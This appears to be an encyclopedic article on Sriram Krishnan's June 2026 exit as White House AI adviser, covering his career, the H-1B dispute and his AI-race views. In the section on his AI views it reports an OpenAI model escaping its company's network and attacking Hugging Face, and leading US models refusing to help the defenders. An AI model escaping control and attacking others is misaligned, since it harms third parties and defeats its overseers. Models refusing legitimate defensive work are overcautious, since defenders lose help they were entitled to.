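# Sriram Krishnan's departure as White House senior AI policy adviser, June 2026

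## Who Sriram Krishnan is, what his job was and what he announced

On 6 June 2026 Sriram Krishnan, President Donald Trump's senior policy adviser on artificial intelligence (AI), announced that he would leave the White House at the end of the month. Krishnan is an American technology executive and investor, originally from India. He spent most of his career running product teams at Microsoft, Facebook, Snap and Twitter, then became a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

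The press reported Krishnan's departure on a Saturday, and he confirmed it on X the same day. Zakrzewski (2026), in the Washington Post's *Top Trump AI/Data Center adviser to leave the White House*, cited one person familiar with his plans, who said Krishnan had told officials he was leaving to start an outside institution that would influence technology policy. Bloomberg's *Trump AI policy adviser Krishnan is giving up White House role* (2026) credited the first reports to the Post and to The Information, a technology news site. In his post, Krishnan wrote that after a break he would help tackle "some of the large challenges facing America on AI", with more to come later. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026), noted that he gave no reason for leaving.

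His post also listed four accomplishments, and most of the arguments about his time in office concern one or another of them.

- The AI Action Plan is the administration's July 2025 blueprint for federal AI policy, with more than 90 recommended actions. Trump ordered it after returning to office and gave his technology advisers six months to come up with it, according to Fortune (2025).
- Krishnan's second item was a set of partnerships to spread American AI. The administration's term for what it wants to spread is the "American AI stack": US chips, cloud services, models and applications, offered abroad as a package.
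- The executive order on a national AI framework, which Trump signed in December 2025, is part of an effort to replace the AI laws of individual states with one national rule.
- The last item was diplomacy with allies. The Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan*, a speaker biography from his time in office, mentions AI delegations to Paris and the Middle East.

The White House used the word "framework" for both the December 2025 order and a proposal for Congress. It unveiled the proposal the week before Bloomberg Government published *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026) on 26 March. Journalists summarizing Krishnan's record do not always make clear which document they mean.

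None of the four items is about checking new AI models before their release, though he spent part of his last weeks in the job on this. Bloomberg reported that in May 2026 he was on the team that helped get Google, Microsoft and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) to agree to give the government early access to their models.

### From Chennai to a16z

Krishnan comes from Chennai, in southern India. His wife, the entrepreneur Aarthi Ramamurthy, has described his upbringing there as typically middle-class (Robison, 2022, *Twitter’s next CEO could be this 6-foot-6 VC who loves pro wrestling*). A mutual friend introduced them in a Yahoo chat room in 2003 to work on a coding project. A Microsoft executive recruited them both in 2007.

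Krishnan moved to the United States that year on an L-1 visa, which lets a company transfer employees from an office abroad. He stayed in Seattle for a little over six years and became a US citizen in 2016, according to Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* (2024). At Microsoft he worked mostly on Azure, the company's cloud computing service. Robison also mentions Visual Studio, Microsoft's software for programmers.

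Krishnan joined Facebook in 2013 and worked on Audience Network, which places ads in other companies' games and apps. In 2016 he moved to Snap, the maker of Snapchat, and helped build its advertising technology shortly before it went public. From 2017 to 2019 he was a senior product director at Twitter, where his teams were responsible for the timeline, direct messages and search. Former colleagues there remembered him as collegial but slow to make decisions, according to a November 2022 Bloomberg report republished by TechCentral.

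Krishnan became a general partner at a16z in early 2021, according to Bloomberg, or in late 2020, according to Axios. A general partner runs a venture fund and decides what it invests in, while the limited partners supply most of the money. In 2023 he moved to London to open the firm's first office outside the United States. His Milken Institute biography, which dates from his time in government, says the office focused on "AI and crypto". But Axios mentioned only early-stage crypto investments in 2024, and Bloomberg described him as a crypto investor in 2022, so AI was probably a smaller part of his work before 2025 than the biography suggests. In November 2024 he said he would leave a16z at the end of the year. Trump had not yet offered him a job when he said this, according to Axios.

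During the pandemic, he and Ramamurthy also started a talk show on Clubhouse, a live audio app that a16z had backed. The show later became a podcast. Its guests included Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z. By the time Trump picked him, Krishnan knew many of the people whose companies he would be dealing with.

### What "former Musk adviser" means

Several reports of his departure led with his past work for Musk, including NTD's *Former Musk Adviser Sriram Krishnan Leaving White House AI Role* (2026). He did advise Musk, but only for a few weeks in the autumn of 2022.

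Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter in October of that year, with $400 million from a16z. Krishnan then tweeted that he was "helping out" Musk "temporarily with some other great people", as quoted in Rediff's *Indian-origin techie 'helping out' Musk to revamp Twitter* (2022). He added that he still had his day job at a16z. Unlike most of Musk's helpers, he had worked at Twitter. According to Bloomberg, his main contribution was helping Musk identify people to lead product and engineering. Behnam Rezaei, who ended up running engineering, had worked closely with Krishnan.

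There was talk at the time that Krishnan might become Twitter's chief executive, but he never did. Robison's article is largely about that possibility. By 20 November 2022, Bloomberg was reporting that he and the other advisers had been less visible at the company for about a week.

The episode matters more for Krishnan's acquaintance with David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had worked with Musk at the payments company PayPal and was in the same small group. The New York Times, in a report carried by the Deccan Herald, named Sacks and Krishnan among the confidants who stayed in San Francisco while Musk flew to New York. Two years later, Sacks and Krishnan both had jobs with Trump.

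### What the post allowed him to do

Trump announced Krishnan's appointment on 22 December 2024, and it set off an immediate backlash on the right over immigration. The president-elect wrote that Krishnan would "help shape and coordinate AI policy across Government" (quoted in American Kahani's *Trump Appoints Internet Entrepreneur Sriram Krishnan as Senior Policy Advisor*, 2024). That is a fair description of the job of a White House staff adviser, who can draft plans and orders, bring agencies and companies together, settle disputes between departments, represent the administration abroad and advise the president.

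Krishnan could do little on his own authority. Only the president can sign an executive order, and agencies issue binding rules for companies and licences to export advanced chips under powers that Congress has given them. Krishnan's post did not need Senate confirmation and carried none of these powers. When the administration imposed export controls on the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, his last month in office, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

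Krishnan's record is hard to measure because everything on his list of accomplishments was either done jointly with others or done by the president. Outsiders learn what an adviser contributed to such work mainly from colleagues and reporters.

Krishnan started at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology and to coordinate federal work on them. Trump chose Michael Kratsios, chief technology officer in the first Trump administration, as OSTP director, a post that requires Senate confirmation. McKenzie (2024) explains in *Trump Names Nominees for OSTP and DOD R&D* that Kratsios would also hold the title of assistant to the president, which does not require confirmation.

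Krishnan formally worked in Kratsios's office, but in practice he also worked with Sacks, whom Trump had named "AI and crypto czar" on 5 December 2024. In Washington, a czar is an official who coordinates one subject across the government, and the title has no fixed legal meaning. Trump said that Krishnan would work closely with Sacks, and Axios (2024) reported that Kratsios would also advise Sacks. Sacks was not in the role full-time (Nover, *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar*). He served as a special government employee, a status that lets people from private life work for the government for up to 130 days a year. Such an arrangement leaves much of the daily work to someone else, and Krishnan was an obvious candidate to do it.

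Sacks moved to an outside advisory council in late March 2026. On 30 March, Axios' *Inside David Sacks' new role shaping Trump's AI agenda* reported, citing US officials, that Krishnan was taking a position at the National Economic Council (NEC) to focus on AI. The NEC is the White House body that coordinates economic policy among departments and brings the results to the president. President Bill Clinton set it up by executive order in 1993, and its director does not need Senate confirmation.

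Krishnan spent about fourteen months at OSTP and about three at the NEC. The move gave him no new legal powers, and the press kept calling him senior policy adviser for AI. It put him alongside Ryan Baasch, an NEC official who had worked with him and Sacks on AI legislation. Axios reported in June that Baasch was the person carrying on their work inside the White House.

### How long he served

Krishnan held the post for 17 months and ten days, from 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, to 30 June 2026. Press accounts differ on how long he served.

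ANI's *White House AI Adviser Krishnan to Step Down* (2026) gives Krishnan's tenure as 18 months, which is a reasonable rounding if one counts from Trump's announcement in December 2024, but Krishnan was not yet in government then. Ramesh (2026), in *Sriram Krishnan leaving White House AI advisory post*, gives "two years", which is too long on any count because Joe Biden was still president two years before Krishnan left.

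### Three terms

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can direct how they use their existing powers, but it cannot create or repeal a statute, and a later president can cancel it with another order. Trump canceled Biden's order on AI safety this way in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The US Constitution ranks federal law above state law, so Congress can pass a statute that overrides state AI laws. A president who wants that result but has only an executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge state laws in court, or can pressure the states in other ways. The state laws remain law in the meantime.

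A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable at the time, so a frontier model of January 2025 was ordinary by the time Krishnan left. Governments watch these models closely because new abilities, such as finding security holes in software, tend to appear in them first. On 2 June 2026, four days before Krishnan's announcement, Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that called on developers to voluntarily give the government access to their models.

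### Timeline, December 2024 to July 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2024 | Trump names David Sacks AI and crypto czar |
| 22 December 2024 | Trump names Krishnan senior policy adviser on AI at OSTP; the backlash begins |
| 20 January 2025 | Krishnan's term in the White House starts |
| February 2025 | He travels to the AI summit in Paris with Vice President JD Vance's delegation |
| May 2025 | He takes part in AI talks in the Middle East around Trump's visit to the region |
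| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs the executive order on a national AI framework and hands Krishnan a pen |
| March 2026 | The White House sends Congress its proposal for a national AI law; Sacks changes roles; Axios reports Krishnan's move to the NEC |
| May 2026 | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to give the government early access to their models |
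| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs the order on AI and cybersecurity |
| 6 June 2026 | Krishnan announces his departure |
| 30 June 2026 | His last day in the post |
| By 3 July 2026 | The Financial Times reports his prediction that Trump will oppose heavy regulation of AI |

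## The December 2024 dispute over his appointment and skilled immigration

Within a day of Trump's announcement, some Trump supporters were attacking Krishnan over his November post about green cards, which let foreigners live and work in the United States permanently. By the end of the week, the argument had moved to H-1B visas, temporary visas for skilled workers, which his post had not been about. *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* (Brady, 2026) still mentioned the dispute when he left.

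### The week of 22 December

Trump named Krishnan on a Sunday, and the next day Laura Loomer, a far-right activist who had traveled with Trump to some of his campaign stops, attacked the choice on X. She called it "deeply disturbing", according to New Lines Magazine, and shared a November post in which Krishnan had supported removing country caps on green cards and opening up skilled immigration. The South Asian Herald quotes her asking how Trump could control immigration after appointing someone who wanted to "REMOVE all restrictions on green card caps". Loomer argued that more foreign workers would hurt American graduates in science and engineering. She also accused Trump's appointees of trying to enrich themselves.

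Sacks replied that she had misread the post. He wrote that Krishnan wanted to remove the caps for individual countries but still thought the government should choose people by their skills and limit the program. Musk answered "Makes sense", according to Infinity Compliance's *Removing H1B cap for Indians?*. Sacks also said that Krishnan would advise on AI and would have no influence over immigration policy.

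Loomer also disliked that Krishnan had donated to Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley. Khanna said he was proud of the support. The Latin Times reported that Loomer wondered whether Trump's voters should "stay home" at the next election. Khanna defended the appointment as an example of American exceptionalism, which probably didn't help Krishnan with his critics.

Musk's main argument was economic. He wrote that there is "essentially infinite potential for job and company creation", so a foreign engineer doesn't have to take a job from an American one. He was sharing a post by the investor Joe Lonsdale, who called Krishnan "America First" and wanted the country to recruit the best people from abroad. But Lonsdale opposed more "low-end" H-1B workers, as quoted in The Federal's *What's the row over Trump's AI adviser Sriram Krishnan's immigration views?*.

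On 26 December Vivek Ramaswamy, whom Trump had picked to lead the new Department of Government Efficiency with Musk, shifted the dispute to American culture. In a long post, he said that technology companies hired so many foreign-born engineers because Americans had come to value the wrong things, and he called for a culture that put "nerdiness over conformity" and "hard work over laziness". Many Trump supporters took this as an insult. Axios described the backlash against Krishnan as a "warmup" for the outrage that followed. On 27 December, Deseret News (2024) wrote that the conversation was "much bigger than Krishnan".

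Matt Gaetz, a former Florida congressman and Trump's first choice for attorney general, also objected. He wrote that Trump's movement had welcomed the technology executives when they joined it, but had never asked them to design an immigration policy.

Trump stayed out of the dispute until Saturday, 28 December, when he told the New York Post he had always liked H-1B visas and had used them at his own properties. The economist Strain (2025) took Trump's support for skilled foreign workers as a sign that he was less nativist than many of his followers. But in June 2020 Trump had suspended entry for most new H-1B workers. His claim about his properties is also doubtful. Fortune (2024) reported that his social media company had used the H-1B program, but the foreign workers the article mentioned at his Mar-a-Lago club were waiters and cooks, who normally come on a different visa. His comments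 did not address country caps on green cards, the subject of Krishnan's post.

### H-1B visas and green cards

The press added to the confusion. Deseret News wrote that Krishnan had posted about expanding the number of work visas. Newser, summarizing an Axios story in *Debate Over Visas Ignites a Rift in Trump World*, wrote that he advocated higher caps on H-1B visas. But Axios reported on 27 December that he had not specifically commented on H-1B visas, and that social media claims otherwise were wrong.

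Congress set separate rules for the two programs.

| | H-1B visa | Employment-based green card |
|---|---|---|
| What it allows | Work for a sponsoring employer for three years, usually renewable to six | Permanent residence, with a free choice of jobs |
| Yearly limit | 65,000, plus 20,000 for people with advanced US degrees | About 140,000, including spouses and children |
| Limit by country of birth | None | 7 percent for any one country |
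| If too many people apply | A lottery | A queue, by date of application |

The H-1B limit has not changed since the dispute. PTI's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026) gave the same two figures in July 2026. Universities and some research organizations are exempt from the limit, so the number of new H-1B workers each year is higher than 85,000.

The two programs overlap when an employer sponsors an H-1B worker for a green card. A worker who has reached a certain stage in the green card process can keep renewing the H-1B visa past six years. Someone from a country with a long queue can therefore remain on a temporary visa for well over a decade.

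### What the country cap does

A company might apply for green cards on the same day for two engineers with master's degrees, one born in India and one born in Estonia, for the same kind of job.

The category for people with advanced degrees gets 28.6 percent of the 140,000 green cards, or about 40,000 a year. People born in any one country can expect roughly seven percent of those, or 2,800. Suppose that 28,000 people born in India, including spouses and children, are already in line. At 2,800 a year, the Indian-born engineer will wait ten years. Far fewer than 2,800 people born in Estonia apply each year, so the Estonian-born engineer waits only if the whole category is full. The limit is based on country of birth, so becoming a citizen of Canada, for example, would not help the Indian-born engineer.

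In the real system, the Indian queue is much longer than 28,000, and some green cards that people from other countries don't use go to those who have waited longest. But the result is similar. In December 2024 the government was giving green cards in this category to Indian-born applicants who had joined the queue in 2012. For most other countries, it had reached people who joined in early 2023.

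So Sacks was about right when he put the Indian wait at 11 years, but he exaggerated when he wrote that people from many other countries had "no wait at all". He also wrote that every country gets the same number of green cards, but seven percent is a ceiling, and most countries use far less.

If Congress removed the cap, the two engineers would be in one queue and get their green cards at about the same time. The Indian-born engineer would wait less than now, and the Estonian-born engineer would wait longer, behind everyone from India who had applied earlier. For some years, most of the green cards in the category would go to people born in India and China. The House of Representatives passed a bill to remove the cap in 2019, 365 to 65, but it did not become law.

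If the country caps were lifted, the government would still issue about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, applicants would need the same qualifications, and the H-1B limit would still be 85,000. Loomer was therefore wrong that lifting the caps meant removing all restrictions. Her criticism of the rest of the post had more basis, because Krishnan did not explain what he meant by opening up skilled immigration, and readers could naturally take the phrase to mean he wanted more of it.

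### The case against more skilled immigration

Trump himself later made a detailed version of the restrictionists' argument about wages in his September 2025 proclamation on H-1B visas, published in the Federal Register as *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025). The foreign-born share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs rose from 17.7 percent in 2000 to 26.1 percent in 2019. Trump cited research that found employers paid H-1B workers in "entry-level" positions 36 percent less than regular full-time workers. He also gave examples of companies that had laid off thousands of Americans while getting approval for thousands of H-1B workers, and wrote that some of those Americans had to train their replacements.

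Trump was collecting evidence for a decision he had already made. His best number comes from a 2017 paper by the economists John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales. They estimated that if companies had not been able to bring in foreign computer scientists, American ones would have earned 2.6 to 5.1 percent more in 2001, and 6.1 to 10.8 percent more Americans would have worked in the field. Trump left out their findings that consumers gained from lower prices and technology companies made higher profits. The estimates are also for 2001, at the end of the dot-com boom. Still, they support the restrictionists' narrow point that American programmers lost something, even if the country as a whole came out ahead.

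A second argument is that employers have power over these workers. H-1B workers who lose their jobs have only a short time to find another sponsor before they must leave the country. Those who change jobs voluntarily may have to repeat part of the green card process. These workers are therefore less likely to ask for a raise or complain about their hours, which can hold down pay for the Americans who work alongside them.

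This argument is a good reason to change the H-1B program but a weaker reason to object to what Krishnan had posted, because the country cap keeps so many Indian-born workers on temporary visas. With a green card, the engineer in the example could quit. A restrictionist could answer that shorter waits would make the H-1B visa more attractive and draw even more applicants from India. But Congress has fixed the number of H-1B visas, and employers already ask for far more than there are.

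Trump had made immigration the main issue of his campaign and presented himself as the candidate of American workers. Many of his voters did not expect him to give jobs to technology investors who wanted more foreign engineers, and Gaetz was speaking for them. But in June 2024, on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, Trump had said that foreign students who graduate from American colleges should automatically get a green card "as part of your diploma". This went much further than lifting the country caps, because it would have increased the number of green cards. His campaign soon qualified the promise. Voters on both sides could reasonably think that Trump had agreed with them.

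### The case for Krishnan

Krishnan's defenders thought a small number of very good engineers and founders make a great difference to a country, and that the United States is unusually good at attracting them. Immigrants have started many of the country's AI companies. The defenders also pointed to China, which has about four times as many people as the United States and trains huge numbers of engineers. The United States cannot match this from its own population, but it can recruit from the rest of the world, including China.

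This is a strong argument for letting in exceptional people, but a less convincing one for the H-1B program as it stood in 2024, when the government chose among qualified applicants by lottery, regardless of how good they were. Lonsdale's remark about "low-end" workers suggests that he knew this.

Visa restrictions will save some jobs for Americans and send others abroad, and it is hard to know in advance how many of each. Pavithran (2026) reports in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is among the large users of H-1B visas that have moved to expand in India as the rules have tightened.

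The simplest defense of Krishnan was that Trump had hired him to work on AI, not immigration. Axios made the same point at the time but added that the two subjects could overlap, since AI companies need skilled workers. In his 2023 order on AI, for example, President Biden told agencies to make it easier for foreign AI specialists to get visas. Krishnan's critics therefore had some reason to think that an AI adviser might weigh in on immigration.

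### Racial abuse

Axios reported that the backlash against Krishnan that week "quickly turned openly racist" and attributed it to anti-Indian racism and his views on immigration. Much of what people wrote about him had nothing to do with wages or visas. Some users attacked Indians in general, and others treated Krishnan as a foreigner, although he had been a US citizen for eight years.

Loomer combined the complaint about employers' power over visa workers with derogatory language about Indians. She said that she was not racist against Indians, but she wrote of "slave laborers from India" and called Krishnan an "opportunistic Indian tech bro". Many people made the same complaint without such language. The presence of racists on the same side does not weaken their argument, but Krishnan's birthplace was not a reason to think him unfit for the job.

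### What happened to visa policy

Sacks had said that Krishnan would have no influence on immigration. Over the next two years, Trump made H-1B visas much harder and more expensive to get, so if Krishnan had any influence, it is hard to see.

On 19 September 2025 Trump signed a proclamation imposing a $100,000 fee on new H-1B workers, for whom employers had been paying about $2,000 to $5,000. The fee at first appeared to apply to every new petition, but a month later the immigration service explained that it covered only workers outside the United States, according to AIP's *Visa and immigration policy*. This exempted foreign students already in the country, who make up a large share of new H-1B workers. By 15 February 2026 only 85 employers had paid the fee, according to a government court filing cited in Best Law Firms' *Court Blocks $100K H-1B Fee*. This figure does not measure how many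 others gave up on hiring from abroad.

The administration also changed the H-1B lottery. Bloomberg Law's *Final Rule to Revamp H-1B Visa Lottery Under White House Review* (2025) described a plan to favor the highest-paid workers in each occupation, and the rule took effect on 27 February 2026. According to Particle News, workers now get one entry at the lowest of four wage levels and four at the highest. This change comes closest to what Lonsdale had asked for, since it keeps the number of visas the same and gives more of them to people whom employers value highly. It is harder on recent graduates, who tend to start at the lower levels.

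Judges have disagreed about the fee. In December 2025 Judge Beryl Howell in Washington ruled that it was lawful because Congress has given presidents broad power to restrict the entry of foreigners. On 8 June 2026, two days after Krishnan announced that he was leaving, Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states that had challenged the fee (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). Sorokin found that the fee was a tax, which the administration had no authority to impose. Raymond's *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Boston refused in July to put that ruling on hold.

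Trump nevertheless extended the fee for another year on 18 September 2026. Anderson (2026), in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, noted that the administration further restricted the hiring of skilled foreigners at the same time. On 30 September a third judge blocked the fee, ruling that the administration had not followed the proper procedure. AIP reported that, as of 23 November 2026, the Department of Homeland Security had suspended the fee while the cases continued.

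The department is also trying to bring the fee back in another way. Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published in August, proposes a charge of $103,265 on every petition that counts toward the yearly limit. The charge would cover people already in the United States, so it would affect far more employers than the first fee did. The department expects 85,000 petitions a year and $8.8 billion in revenue, according to IANS's *US proposes $103,265 fee for H-1B visas* (2026). Those figures assume that employers will keep using every available visa at the new price. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, expects demand to fall sharply and thinks some of the 85,000 visas could go unused, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026). The proposal was open for public comment until 24 September. By law, immigration fees can only cover the government's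 costs, and AIP expects lawsuits over whether this fee exceeds them.

Trump's proclamation gives some indication of who was responsible for the fee. He asked the secretaries of state, labor and homeland security and the attorney general to recommend whether to extend it, and told them to report through his homeland security adviser, Stephen Miller, who has long wanted less immigration. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the fee in public. NAM's *White House Announces New Application Fee for H-1B Visas* quotes him saying it would make companies "hire Americans". The proclamation gives no role to OSTP, where Krishnan was working at the time.

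That does not show what Krishnan said in private. He could have raised the issue with other White House advisers, and a proclamation doesn't record who argued against it. He may have stayed out of the matter, as Sacks said he would, or he may have spoken up for skilled immigrants and lost. The AI Action Plan was the obvious place for him to ask for more foreign AI researchers, as Biden's order had done, but the lack of any such proposal fits either explanation. Neither Krishnan nor Trump could have removed the country caps, which are set by a statute that only Congress can change.

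## His view of AI: a race with China and doubt about imminent superintelligence

According to *The Architects of AI Are TIME's 2025 Person of the Year* (Campbell, 2025), Krishnan had spent a year before he joined the government telling friends, colleagues and podcast listeners that the United States had to win an AI race with China. He made the same case in office and after he left. He gave his longest account of it in an interview with the lawyer John Quinn, recorded on 28 July 2026 for the podcast *Law, disrupted*.

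### The race

At a POLITICO summit on 16 September 2025, Krishnan called AI "an existential race with China" (Adragna and Chatterjee, *We don't want California to set the rules for AI*, 2025). The next day, at another summit, he called the race a "business strategy" (Axios, 2025). In the same conversation, he said that the race was about chips, models and applications together, that both the economy and national security depended on it, and that he would measure success by market share (Axios, *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025).

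These two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a company can win back lost market share but an existential race can be lost only once. Krishnan probably meant that the country supplying the world's AI would gain lasting wealth and military power. Beall (2025) had told a House committee in June that there were two races with China, one for commercial dominance and one toward AI more capable than humans. Market share is a sensible measure of the commercial race, but it would not show who was ahead in the other one or whether winning it was safe.

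Krishnan thinks American companies will win if the government lets them build, or "cook", a phrase he borrows from Sacks. At the POLITICO summit he compared AI to the internet in the 1990s and warned that heavy rules could stifle it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). He told the Financial Times on 3 July 2026 that there would be no "FDA for AI", and that making companies hire "a team of lawyers" before releasing a model would put "sand in the gears" (PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*). As an example, he told Quinn that he couldn't use Meta's Muse Spark model on a trip to Europe after he left the White House, because Meta had found it too complicated to launch there.

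The comparison with the internet is partly persuasive, since American companies came to dominate the internet under light regulation. But an AI system might break into a power plant's computers on its own, a risk nobody worried about with new web browsers in the 1990s.

Krishnan spent much of the interview complaining about President Biden, whose administration, he said, "purely focused on existential risks" and made it very hard for allies to get American technology. He said he spent a day talking to ambassadors after Vance's speech at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and that many of them were angry. They told him that their countries were helping the United States elsewhere, but it wouldn't sell them things that an American teenager could get.

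Krishnan's complaint about exports is stronger than the rest of his criticism. The word "purely" is wrong, because Biden's 2023 AI order also dealt with jobs, privacy, discrimination and visas for foreign specialists. Krishnan also conflated two policies when he said that Trump had helped allies by canceling an executive order in his first days in office. The limits on selling chips abroad were in a separate Commerce Department rule, which remained in place until later.

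Krishnan accepts that AI is dangerous in some ways. In 2025 he said the government should be involved in testing standards and in keeping sensitive equipment away from adversaries. But he told Quinn that the best way to handle risks was "through more technology, more innovation". If a model is good at finding security holes, for example, he thought Americans should use it to fix their own systems before anyone else can attack them. He also liked a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body to set standards for the most capable models. Krishnan compared it to the film industry's ratings system, which kept the government from having to judge every movie.

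His best example was an incident from about a week earlier, in which an OpenAI model broke out of the company's network and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face tried to defend itself with the leading American models, but they refused because the work resembled hacking. It then successfully used a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Krishnan concluded that the United States needs better open-weight models of its own.

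That is a reasonable conclusion, and the story is good evidence that overcautious models can leave defenders without help. But it fits awkwardly with the rest of his argument, because more technology was the cause of the attack as well as the remedy. Krishnan said it might be one of the first cases of a model escaping containment, which people who worry about existential risk had been predicting for years.

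He had also become less confident about the race. In September 2025 he spoke of "an insurmountable lead" for the United States if it kept building. In July 2026 he told Quinn that it was ahead, but that "the lead is small". Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had just released its Kimi K3 model, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that companies had already been switching from expensive American models to cheaper Chinese ones. To show that America was still ahead, Krishnan asked Quinn which models he used. Quinn named Claude and OpenAI's models, though one American lawyer's choices are weak evidence of what people use in other countries.

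A smaller lead doesn't prove that Krishnan's approach failed, since the lead might have shrunk faster under stricter rules. Two kinds of evidence would help in judging it. One is the share of the world's AI use that runs on American models. Krishnan suggested measuring this in tokens, the fragments of words that models process, but Axios pointed out that this would be particularly hard to do for Chinese systems. The other is a record of what delays American companies. If regulation has held up few models, and shortages of chips and electricity have held up many, cutting rules for AI models will do little to win the race.

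### The DeepSeek briefing

DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released a new model on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. The model seemed to rival the best American ones, and DeepSeek said it had built it in a few months with less advanced chips. Krishnan told Quinn that people "all the way to the Oval Office", including Trump, wanted to know what DeepSeek was and whether it could really work so cheaply. He was a few hours from being sworn in as a White House employee, so he entered on a guest pass to brief them. Campbell gives much the same account, placing it in Trump's first week and describing Krishnan as still waiting for his badge.

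Some online profiles of Krishnan say that Time credited him with the "wake-up call that we needed", which led to Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI and its partners to build data centers.

Time's article does not say this. The words come from Dean Ball, who helped write the AI Action Plan and was talking about DeepSeek's breakthrough. The next paragraph mentions that Trump announced Stargate in the same week, but does not link it to Krishnan's briefing. A connection is very unlikely, because the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate on 21 January, one day after Krishnan's term began. Companies need more than a day to put together a project of that size.

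The briefing still mattered to Krishnan, who felt "both vindicated and alarmed", in Campbell's words. DeepSeek was strong evidence that the race was close, but weaker evidence for his remedy, because it caught up with American companies even though they faced few binding federal rules on AI.

### Was imminent AGI "proven wrong"?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as a human expert. Superintelligence would outperform the best humans. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after a long build-up, and many users were disappointed. In the following weeks, Krishnan wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

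Krishnan didn't explain in the post who had been harmed, but judging by his complaints about Biden, he probably had government policy in mind. Much of his case depends on how soon AGI is coming. An official who expects one company to reach AGI in a year or two will want to watch the leading labs closely and keep the best chips at home. If progress will be gradual, with several companies close together, it makes more sense to sell as much American AI as possible.

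Some credible observers shared his doubt in 2025. Surveys had found that many AI researchers expected AGI to be decades away. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* quoted research showing that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, often wrote working code that programmers could not easily use as it was. Many benchmarks may therefore have overstated how useful the agents were. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long criticized AI hype, wrote in the New York Times that AGI by 2027 now seemed remote. But Marcus's own estimate was roughly 8 to 15 years, which many people would still call soon.

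Krishnan's critics replied that GPT-5 was a poor test. A commentator who posts on X as Prinz pointed out that OpenAI had chosen to give the name to a cheap, fast model. OpenAI could have used it four months earlier for a previous model, or waited four months and used it for an experimental model that had performed at gold-medal level in international mathematics and programming contests. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, thought that OpenAI had overhyped the model and bungled the launch, but that the improvement was roughly on trend and that the trend, if it held, would transform the world. On 31 August Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that companies would probably be able to build what Anthropic calls "powerful AI" by the end of 2026 and run many copies of it in 2027.

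Others argued that the government should prepare even if it doubted such dates. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thought that drastic change within three years was hard to rule out and that AGI within ten was likely enough to justify strong action. On this view, officials should start before they are sure, because hiring people who can test models, agreeing with companies on access, and protecting hospitals and power plants would take too long to leave until a dangerous model appears.

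Krishnan's own account of 2026 supports them. He told Quinn that the administration learned about Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, only a week or two before the company announced Project Glasswing, its program for using the model to improve security. The government felt it had been "caught by surprise". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described officials who had all but sneered at AI safety a year earlier and were now reconsidering. Krishnan could fairly answer that a government can prepare for hacking without believing in AGI, but a White House that had expected faster progress would probably have been less surprised.

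AI has advanced quickly since his post. By December 2026 the strongest models could often do a day or more of a skilled programmer's work on their own, and AI had solved mathematical problems that had been open for generations. Models are still weaker at open-ended work, where answers are harder to check, and people disagree about whether any of them count as AGI. Krishnan was right if he only meant that AGI would not arrive within a few months of GPT-5. If he meant that it was many years away, one disappointing release could not have proved that, and such a long timeline looks much less likely now.

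His view seems to have shifted too. In the July 2026 interview he said that "we are riding this exponent", that models would keep getting better faster, and that the next 18 months to two years would be critical. He did not mention his earlier post, and he could believe in rapid progress without expecting AGI. But he also said that governments, starting with the American one, were only now recognizing the consequences, which is close to what his critics were saying in 2025.

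Clark's forecast has dates, so it can be used to settle the matter. If AI systems can do a good AI researcher's whole job by the end of 2027, including choosing what to work on, the idea that Krishnan called harmful was basically correct. Krishnan will have been closer to the truth than his critics, though not because of GPT-5, if companies still need people for most of that job.

### Who caused the backlash?

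Krishnan has also blamed the public backlash against the AI industry on the industry's own "doomer" messages. "Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. Sacks had made a related charge in November 2025, when he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust (Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

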